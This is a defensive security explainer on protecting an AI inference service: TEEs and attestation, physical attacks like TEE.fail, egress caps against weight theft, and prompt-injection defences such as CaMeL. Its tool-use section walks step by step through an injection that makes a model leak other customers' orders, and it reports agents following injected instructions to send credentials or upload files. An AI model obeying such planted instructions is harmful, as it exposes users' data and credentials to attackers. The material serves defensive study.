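Each step down the table costs more. Suppose ten customers each bring a small model that fits in a seventh of a GPU, the smallest MIG partition on an A100. They would need two GPUs with MIG, ten if each customer had a whole GPU, and 80 if each had a dedicated host with eight GPUs, 70 of which would sit idle. A provider can reduce this expense by offering dedicated hosts only to customers who need them, or by renting hosts with fewer GPUs.

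The chat company can keep all its customers on one engine, since they send only text. But it shouldn't put the tool runner on a GPU host to use spare capacity. Customers can influence the programs the tool runner executes, so this would let them run code on a machine that holds the model weights.

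## Can weights and prompts stay protected if the serving host is compromised?

Weights and prompts can stay secret from an intruder who takes over the host's operating system if the inference engine runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operator and operating system are not meant to read. But a flaw in the software inside the TEE still exposes everything that software handles, and researchers with physical access to a server have defeated the protection with equipment costing less than $1,000. Separately, limiting how much data can leave the GPU hosts protects the weights because they are so large, but it does nothing for prompts or keys.

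### How confidential inference works

An ordinary virtual machine mainly protects the host from the tenant, whereas a TEE also protects the tenant from the host. The usual name for running a model inside one is confidential inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design, which assumes that attackers control everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. In the chat service, it would work like this:

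1. The host loads the inference engine into a TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code, which changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The engine creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and the public key. This signed evidence is the attestation.
3. A key service holds the key to the encrypted weights. It checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches an approved version of the engine. It then encrypts the weights key with the engine's public key and sends it back through the host, which can't read it.
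4. The engine recovers the weights key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto a protected GPU.
5. The customer's device also checks the attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that only the engine can read it.
6. The engine decrypts the prompt, computes the answer and encrypts it before it leaves the TEE.

An intruder who controls the host can still shut the engine down, but can't read the weights or the conversation from memory.

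The first four steps protect the weights and the last two protect the prompts, so a company can adopt either part without the other. The fifth step is awkward for the chat service because its application server has to read each prompt to add the company's instructions and the customer's records. If the application server stays outside the TEE, an intruder on it can still read conversations. The company could move the server into a TEE too, but then a flaw in any of the server's code could also expose the data, and that is much more code to protect.

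### Bringing the GPU inside

The GPU is a separate device from the main processor, so the protected area has to extend to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches.

In the first approach, the GPU has its own TEE, which keeps decrypted data in the GPU's private memory, switches off debugging features and produces its own attestation. NVIDIA's H100 supports this. In one version, only the GPU can decrypt the data, and programs on the main processor pass it along encrypted. In the other, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU, so both TEEs have to be secure.

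In the second approach, the GPU has no such features, or the company doesn't use them. Instead, either hardware rules let only the processor's TEE use the GPU, or the company treats a whole virtual machine, including its GPU, as the TEE. Data then travels to the GPU unencrypted, so this approach doesn't fully protect it. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also brings an entire operating system into the protected area.

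The paper leaves out the links between GPUs, which a company whose model needs several of them also has to protect.

### Who controls the key?

An intruder may not need to attack the TEE if they can change the rules for releasing the key. Suppose the chat company uses its cloud provider's key service, and somebody steals the company's cloud administrator account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the thief could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's policy to accept their own requests, and decrypt the weights. Similarly, the owner's token in the October attack on LiteLLM let the intruder switch off the approval rules.

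The company could run its own key service on a separate machine, which an attacker with a stolen cloud account couldn't reconfigure. But it would have to build the service securely, and a mistake in checking attestations could release the key to a malicious program. A third option is to keep the key service inside the TEE, which is also hard to build. The company could also keep the key service offline except when an engine is starting, which would suit the chat service because its engine runs for weeks at a time.

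Old versions of the engine are another risk. If the company fixes a serious flaw but the key service still accepts the old version's fingerprint, an intruder can start that version, get the weights key released to it, and exploit the flaw. The company has to withdraw approval from the old version as well as install the new one.

An attestation shows which code is running, but someone still has to decide whether that code is safe. If the company had built its engine with a malicious package and approved the result, the attestation would still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. This would catch tampering on one party's build machine, but not a malicious package that every party downloads.

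### Services that already use it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the servers keep no user data after a request, and that logs can contain only approved fields. Before sending anything, a device checks the server's software against a public log of the versions Apple has published.

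In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers combine NVIDIA's protected GPUs, Intel processors with TDX, a TEE technology, and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the host software so outsiders can inspect it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the Google servers were still in preview and that Apple was running its own servers alongside them.

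This design layers defences inside the protected area. A separate process reads each incoming request first, the inference software restarts frequently, and a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input holds the keys. An intruder who exploits a flaw in how requests are read therefore still has to reach the keys, and may lose access at the next restart. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on hardware from at least two vendors, so a forger would have to defeat each vendor's hardware.

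Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, built on its own AI chips. Google says administrators can't access the workloads and that the servers check each other's attestations before exchanging user data. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system but excluded the confidential computing platform based on AMD's processors. NCC Group found that the relay that hides where requests come from had a timing leak that could sometimes reveal who a user was. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the timing noisy.

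Smaller companies can use the same approach. Google Cloud offers its customers software that checks a server's attestation and then sends it encrypted prompts.

### Flaws in the protected software

Apple's system has had a serious flaw in its own software. A program that sets up each server downloads archives and unpacks them with full privileges. Sentry found that the program didn't check the file names inside some archives, so a file whose name pointed to another folder could end up anywhere on the server. Two other checks could have prevented this, but one was an empty function in the published source code and the other, a check of the archive's fingerprint, was optional.

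Apple's research environment runs a genuine copy of the server software in a virtual machine. In that environment, an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could redirect its records about inference to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery, which Amir (2026) credits to Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

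The flawed program was part of the software Apple had published, so a device could not have avoided the problem by checking that a server ran genuine Apple software. But publishing the software let an outsider find and report the flaw.

An inference engine gives attackers more opportunities, since it reads prompts from strangers and its code changes every few weeks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn about the programs inside a TEE that look up addresses or fetch keys, because a compromised host can send them malicious replies. They recommend removing from the TEE everything that inference doesn't need.

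TEEs can have flaws too. In August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) reported vulnerabilities in the firmware for Intel's TDX that allowed an intruder who controlled the host to bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory without physical access to the machine.

### An attestation from the wrong machine

A customer can check a genuine server's attestation and still send the prompt to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the standard protocol for encrypted web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests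 from WhatsApp.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that some of these attacks depend on stealing a credential the server reuses. It proposes tying the attestation to the current connection and checking the service's identity separately. The two checks are useful together only if they apply to the same machine.

### Physical attacks

TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, broke the server TEEs of both Intel and AMD. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and a simple soldering iron.

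The researchers could not decrypt the data directly, but the same value at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text. When Intel's software signs an attestation, it looks up values in a small table, and a secret number determines which entries it uses. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every entry, then matched each later lookup to one of them. Each match revealed a few bits of the secret number, and a single signature gave them enough to work out the signing key.

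With that key, they could forge an Intel attestation for any program on any computer. They also presented another machine's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so work that appeared to run on protected hardware ran with no protection.

An outsider could therefore use TEE.fail without physical access to the chat company's servers. They could buy a server, extract its key at home, and forge an attestation for the approved engine. If they could connect to the company's key service, and the service accepted any genuine Intel machine, it would send them the weights key. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

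The company can prevent attacks that use forged attestations by accepting only machines it knows. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. Anyone checking an attestation then compares the identifier in it with the one in the certificate, which takes about five milliseconds. A forged attestation still contains the identifier of the attacker's own processor, so it doesn't match. AMD has a similar scheme for cloud providers, and Intel has one for the owners of its machines. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google hardware in its system, which should help in the same way.

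None of these schemes protects a machine that an attacker can physically reach. Chuang and colleagues also took a key from a protected program's memory without forging an attestation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also control the operating system, but the attack then takes only three minutes.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their TEEs are meant to stop, and Intel has said it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel's older TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel changed the encryption to protect up to a terabyte, the kind of capacity large models need. Sakurai doesn't expect a robust hardware fix soon.

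This undermines one of the main reasons for using confidential inference, which is to avoid trusting the cloud provider. With current processors, a customer still has to trust anyone who can physically open the server. Far fewer people can do that than can log in to it, so the protection is still useful.

### Limiting what can leave

The weights are hard to steal quickly because they are so large. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the research institute MIRI, puts a leading model's weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more. If the chat company caps the rate at which data can leave its GPU hosts, an intruder with full control of those hosts still needs time to copy the weights out. The table gives the time to copy out one terabyte of weights, and the time for the same weights compressed to a quarter of the size by storing each number less precisely.

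| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 7.6 months |

The median intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days, so the company would need an alarm for unusual amounts of outgoing data as well as a cap of 10 megabits per second.

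The cap has to let customers' answers through. Suppose the chat service's 2,000 daily customers each get 20 answers of about 2,000 characters. That is 80 megabytes a day, or an average of about 7 kilobits per second. Even if traffic peaks at ten times the average, a cap of 100 kilobits per second would be enough for the text. Sending each answer a word at a time adds overhead, so the company might need closer to 1 megabit per second.

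*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that limiting total outgoing data might stop even an intruder with complete control of the inference servers from taking the weights. The argument is strongest for a large model with few users. A service with 1,000 times as many customers as the chat company would need a cap of at least 100 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in 22 hours. Services that generate video would need a far higher cap per customer.

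A cap does not protect small secrets. At 10 megabits per second, a 256-bit key takes about 26 microseconds to send, and a 2,000-character prompt takes less than two milliseconds. The weights are also at risk if an encrypted copy is in cloud storage outside the cap, because an intruder can download it from there and needs to get only the key past the cap. The weights store and any backups therefore have to be behind the same cap as the GPU hosts.

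The cap also has to be on a device that the GPU hosts can't reconfigure, and it has to apply to their combined outbound traffic. If each host had its own cap, an intruder who controls ten hosts could send a tenth of the weights from each.

A hidden channel as slow as the timing leaks between GPU tenants would take years to exfiltrate a large model's weights. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* therefore argues that defenders can tolerate low rates of leakage.

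### From RAND's 2024 report to current practice

The best-known recommendations for protecting weights come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. SecurityWeek summarised the main ones as making confidential computing standard, restricting access to the weights, and hardening systems against attempts to copy the weights out. The report defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target.

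According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two levels require a TEE that resists physical attacks, an encryption key that the TEE creates and never releases, and audited code. Chuang and colleagues say TEE.fail affects nearly all available server TEEs, which suggests that most commercial servers don't meet the first requirement.

In May 2025 Anthropic reported on the measures it had adopted under ASL-3, its standard for protecting a model's weights from most attackers. These included preliminary caps on outgoing data. The company said the work had already forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders. It expected eventually to lower the caps enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. It also said it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

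RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with strictly separated parts and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. It says companies could build such facilities with existing technology, but the limited connectivity and fixed software make them suitable mainly for national security and emergency response. Another RAND report covers algorithmic insights, the ideas behind how a company builds its models. These can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so capping network traffic does little to protect them.

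Companies rarely say which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, the speaker estimated that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4.

### Which intruders does each measure stop?

The table assumes that the chat company rents its GPU hosts and uses both measures.

| Intruder | Confidential inference | Cap on outgoing data |
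|---|---|---|
| Outsider who controls the host | Hides weights and prompts unless the TEE or its software has a flaw | Slows theft of the weights |
| Neighbouring tenant who has escaped to the host | Same, although some timing leaks may remain | Helps only if it covers the neighbour's traffic too |
| Cloud operator | Stops staff who log in remotely, but not those who can open the server | Little help if the operator controls the network |
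| Insider at the chat company | Little help if they can approve code or change the key policy | Slows theft unless they can raise the cap |

The two measures work well together against an outsider. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the engine to reach the decrypted weights inside the TEE, the cap still limits how fast they can copy the weights out. The cap doesn't depend on the engine's code, so the same flaw is unlikely to defeat both measures.

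Protecting against insiders requires a different control. Anthropic requires any employee who wants access to its weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. The chat company could apply the same rule to approving a new version of the engine, changing the key policy and raising the cap. Otherwise, one administrator might be able to undo both protections.

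Two-person approval has limits as well, since two employees who work together can approve each other's requests. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders without access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes attacks by insiders who have that access or can request it, and by state programmes that target the company specifically.

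## What changes when the service lets a model use tools?

When a model can use tools, anyone whose text it reads may be able to use them too. A web backend normally keeps strangers' text from controlling how it uses its credentials, for example by using parameterised queries. A model has no such mechanism and receives the company's instructions, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, so an instruction in any of them can affect what it does next.

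David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a model that can use tools an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves. Ordinary software can be fixed to prevent this, but the article argues that a model probably can't be. Designers should therefore assume that prompt injection gives an attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. In effect, the prompt connects the compartment that receives untrusted text to the one that holds the credentials.

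### From a product page to stolen records

Suppose the chat company gives its model two tools. One looks up orders, using a password that can read every customer's records, and the other fetches web pages through the tool runner. An attack might go like this:

1. An attacker adds text to a paper supplier's product page, telling any AI assistant to look up recent orders and include them in the address of another web page.
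2. A customer asks whether that paper is good value. The model requests the page, the tool runner fetches it, and the application server adds its text to the prompt.
3. The model follows the added instruction and requests other customers' orders. The application server runs the query, because the model has permission to use this tool.
4. The model requests a page on the attacker's server, with the orders in its address. The tool runner fetches it, and the attacker reads the orders in the server's log.

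The attacker never connected to the chat service or exploited a flaw in its code. The components used only connections that the default-deny rules allowed.

This theft needs untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out in the same session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends keeping the three apart unless a person approves. Removing any one of them would stop the theft, but customers may want a service that combines all three. David C cites a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the model couldn't look up orders after reading the supplier's page, so it couldn't tell the customer whether the paper was cheaper than their last order.

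### Filters and training

A company could instead try to detect malicious text before the model reads it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but smaller effect with a filter called PIGuard. The filter blocked every attack in a fixed test, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time when the agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini, and 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PIGuard and another filter also reduced the completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text the agent needed. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard 54% of the time when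 the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as an online to-do list, and 17% of the time when the user spelled out the task. An instruction in a to-do list is hard to filter out because the user asked the agent to follow the list.

Companies also train models to ignore injected instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the largest query budget.

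Even a 0.1% success rate matters to a busy service. If the poisoned product page came up in 1,000 conversations, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a hijack, there would be a 63% chance of at least one hijack. Filters and training are useful layers, but the company also needs to limit the damage when they fail.

### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

The inference engine only needs to produce text. The application server can decide whether to carry out a tool call in that text, and the tool runner can execute it on a separate host with no credentials. The model's output is untrusted input to the software that parses it, so the application server has to check it as strictly as it would check a request from the internet.

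Anthropic once ran Claude's generated code in the same container as credentials, so an attacker using prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. It chose this over narrowing their permissions, which would have required predicting what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited credential. Generated programs now can't log in to the database themselves, so Anthropic has to build a controlled way to supply each kind of data.

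The order tool should use the customer's signed token, so that it runs with the customer's permissions instead of the service's. The poisoned page can then expose only the records of customers who ask about that paper, instead of all 100,000 customers' records. But the model can no longer answer questions such as what other offices of the same size buy, unless the company prepares anonymous totals.

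A user's own permissions can still be too broad. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, little distinguished them from a legitimate request. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would reliably stop this kind of attack.

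The company also has to check the arguments of each tool call. Fetching a supplier's page is harmless, but fetching an address that contains a customer's orders leaks those orders. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) describe a strict rule: any argument that decides whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount, must appear in the user's request or be confirmed by the user. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks, using 15 openly available models, most of them small.

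None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28% of harmless tasks, compared with 59% without a defence. If a chat customer asked for "the same paper as last time", they would have to confirm the product number, because it appears only in the order history. The rule also doesn't check the text of messages, so an injection could still add false information to an email to the right person.

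Some systems have a model write the rules. Progent has a model list the permitted tool calls based on the user's request and update the list as the task proceeds. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent reduced successful attacks on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool the rule-writing model succeeded no more often. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and in Xu and colleagues' test some attacks got past Progent's rules on 14 of the 15 models. Rules written by the company's engineers can't be influenced by a web page, and they tend to miss different actions from a model-based check. But somebody has to update them for every new tool.

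Default-deny egress would have blocked the last step of the product-page attack, because the attacker's server would not have been on the list of approved destinations. The list also has to restrict which requests the service can make to each destination. Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork needs to connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its network filter allowed those connections. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's key, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible-looking message. Strict egress rules also prevent the chat service from reading a new supplier's website until somebody approves it.

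To stop one session from affecting the next, the tool runner can start a fresh sandbox for each conversation and delete it afterwards. Customers then can't return to a half-finished spreadsheet unless the company stores it elsewhere. Even after the sandbox is deleted, the chat service keeps saved conversations and includes them in later prompts, so an injected instruction that gets into a saved answer can come back the next day. Podala Narasimha recommends recording the source of everything in an agent's memory and reviewing text from untrusted sources before keeping it.

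For irreversible actions, such as placing an order, the company can require a person's approval. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of requests, and it says they paid less attention as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Adding a sandbox reduced requests by 84%, because actions inside it no longer needed permission.

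The approval also has to apply to one exact action, or a hijacked agent could get approval for one order and place another. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets the agent use it only once. The system also separates planning, policy checks, execution and auditing. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, and its sandbox accounted for the final drop from 30.8%. It also wrongly blocked about one in nine legitimate actions.

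### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha's October 2026 paper combines most of these controls in a reference architecture for agents that run Kubernetes clusters. These agents read logs and alerts, then restart or resize services. Narasimha assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The paper is a design study with no measured attack rates or delays.

The service uses two agents. A reader examines logs but can't change anything, and a planner chooses actions but sees only the reader's summaries. Neither can connect to the cluster's control interface. Their tool calls go to a tool gateway, which checks the agent, the user, the tool and the arguments against written rules. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make the changes, and the cluster checks each change again. Generated code runs in a separate sandbox for each session. The gateway also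 blocks any tool whose description has changed since somebody approved it, because the model reads these descriptions and an attacker could hide instructions in them.

In live systems, the agent can read freely and propose changes for a person to accept. It needs approval to make a change directly, and it can't delete anything. Limits on repeated actions help even without an attacker, for example when an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because its database is down.

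In one of the paper's examples, a log entry contains an instruction for the agent to reduce a shop's checkout service to zero running copies. If the planner follows the instruction, the tool gateway should reject the number zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, a rule in the cluster is supposed to reject it instead. But the paper's sample rule would let the request through, because it applies only to the agents' accounts and the request would come from a tool server with a different account.

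This gap is easy to fix, because the paper says elsewhere that the cluster's rules should also cover the tool servers. The paper also proposes switching off the upper layers to test whether the lower ones still block an attack, which should reveal such a gap. Jing's tests of the working system found four defects that design review had missed.

The restrictions also make the agent less useful. Podala Narasimha notes that blocking outbound traffic breaks tools that fetch documentation, that approvals delay repairs, and that the reader's summaries lose detail. Some attacks remain possible, such as a misleading summary or a subtly harmful proposal that a reviewer accepts.

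### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers described in 2025, separates an agent's control flow from its data flow. Control flow is which actions the agent takes and in what order, and data flow is which values go into them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder:

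1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so it may be untrustworthy.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows only trusted addresses. If the address isn't trusted, it can ask the user.

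An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the email. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which was a weakness in Willison's earlier two-model design. CaMeL's third and fourth steps deal with this weakness.

In the chat service, the privileged model would write a plan to fetch the product page and report the price. The page couldn't trigger a search of other customers' orders, but it could still contain a false price, which CaMeL isn't designed to prevent.

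In the original tests, as Narisetty and colleagues summarise them, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Later tests mostly confirmed the security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In Xu and colleagues' test, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the completion of harmless tasks fell from 59% to 25%. Many of the small models couldn't write programs that ran, and one failed in 68% of its attempts.

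CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Strong models still need good policies. *Ajar* (2026) found that CaMeL with Claude Sonnet 5 permitted every necessary step in only 37 of 92 tasks.

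CaMeL also has security gaps. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) planted false data instead of instructions, and 23.1% of these attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode. None succeeded against its strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's choices. CaMeL's developers showed that private data can leak through side channels, such as an error that an attacker triggers.

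The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the chat company adds a second agent to send emails. If the first agent includes text from the supplier's page in its request, the second agent treats that text as its user's instruction. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent used it separately. All the remaining successes came from such handovers, and none succeeded after the researchers made the agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted them all without CaMeL.

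In *AutoDojo*, where attackers did adapt, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to control an agent's shell commands and found no clear benefit, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. The lack of clear benefit may be because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so it is harder to write useful rules for a shell than for a tool that only looks up orders.

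CaMeL is least suited to tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the action. For example, a customer might ask the chat service to order whatever a colleague's email requests. The privileged model can't plan the order without reading the email, but reading it lets an attacker who wrote it influence the plan. The service could ask the customer to approve the proposed order, but the customer would then have to check every item. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for defences of this kind.

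## Which controls should come first, and when does another one do harm?

The first controls should usually remove something, such as an internet-facing service, an unused permission or a spare copy of the weights. Studies of real breaches support this, and removing things gives attackers nothing new to exploit. Adding another security product does harm when it gives attackers an easier route than the one it closes, or when it takes up staff time needed for more important work.

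### Security products as a way in

Security products often need more access than the systems they protect. A firewall connects to both the internet and the internal network, and a monitoring program may read every file on a machine. An intruder who takes over the product gets the same access. The intruder who breached Capital One came in through a firewall meant to filter out malicious requests.

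Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, and by using stolen credentials in 13%. Network equipment, which includes firewalls and ordinary routers, was a target in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The 2025 report put the earlier figure at 0.3%, but Verizon has since moved some remote-access cases into the category and appears to have recalculated the older number, so the tripling is probably real.

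Insurance claims suggest a larger problem with ransomware. In 73% of the insurer At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims with a known entry point, attackers came in through a virtual private network (VPN), which gives staff remote access to internal systems. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that this was up from 38% in 2023. But in a survey of victims by the security company Sophos (2026), only 8% of attacks started at a VPN and 21% at a firewall. The two companies have different customers, and one device often serves as both firewall and VPN, so victims may classify the same break-in differently.

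None of these figures shows that companies would be safer without VPNs, because they leave out the attacks that VPNs stopped. For example, suppose the chat company's engineers log in to the control plane directly over the internet, and an intruder has a 10% chance each year of getting in that way. A VPN appliance halves this to 5%, but the appliance itself could also let an intruder through to the control plane. If the yearly chance of that is 3%, the total risk is about 8%, so the VPN helps. If it is 6%, the total is 10.7%, and the company would be safer without the VPN. The VPN stops helping when the appliance's own risk reaches about 5.3%.

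Where a company stands relative to that point depends largely on how quickly it installs updates. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of them to fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so the workload has probably grown since.

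A small addition to this workload can have a large effect. Suppose the chat company's one infrastructure engineer can install 20 urgent updates a month, and the existing software needs 18. A new product that needs three more brings the total to 21, so the backlog grows by one update every month. The delayed updates can include those for the gateway and the inference engine, as well as those for the new product. Alerts cause the same problem. Cleghorn's objection to the overhead of stacking products is therefore strongest for a team that is already near its limit.

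### The CrowdStrike outage

A security product can also take a service down without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks, crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Part of the sensor runs in the kernel and loads early at startup so that it can catch malicious programs that start before ordinary software, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

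CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that the company added in February, which had 21 fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked it up. One of the July rules required a specific value there. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed the machine.

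CrowdStrike had several checks, but none compared the number of fields with the number of values. Its 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in the last field. A separate validation program examined the new rules but was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. Adding more tests of the same kind would therefore not have helped.

The company also released the rules without a staged rollout. It treats them as configuration data, which lets it respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. After the outage, it added the missing checks, began releasing rules to successively larger groups of machines, and gave customers more control over when to receive them.

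The chat company's ten cells would not have contained a failure like this if they all ran the same sensor and updated it at the same time. If one cell received each update an hour before the others, a bad update would take down only a tenth of the service. The other nine cells would go without the newest detection rules for that hour, which is usually a good trade. The company should stage updates to detection rules and settings as well as code.

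### What insurers' data show

In Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with later US claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

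| Control | Ratio | Companies that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on each machine | 2.23 | 82% |
| A security monitoring team, in-house or hired | 2.19 | 88% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests | 1.76 | 89% |
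| Target of fixing critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The highest ratio is also one of the least certain, because only 4% of companies lacked tools to enforce secure settings. In a study of 1,000 companies, that would be 40. If 3% of the others had an incident, seven incidents among those 40 would give a ratio of about 5.8, and four would give 3.3.

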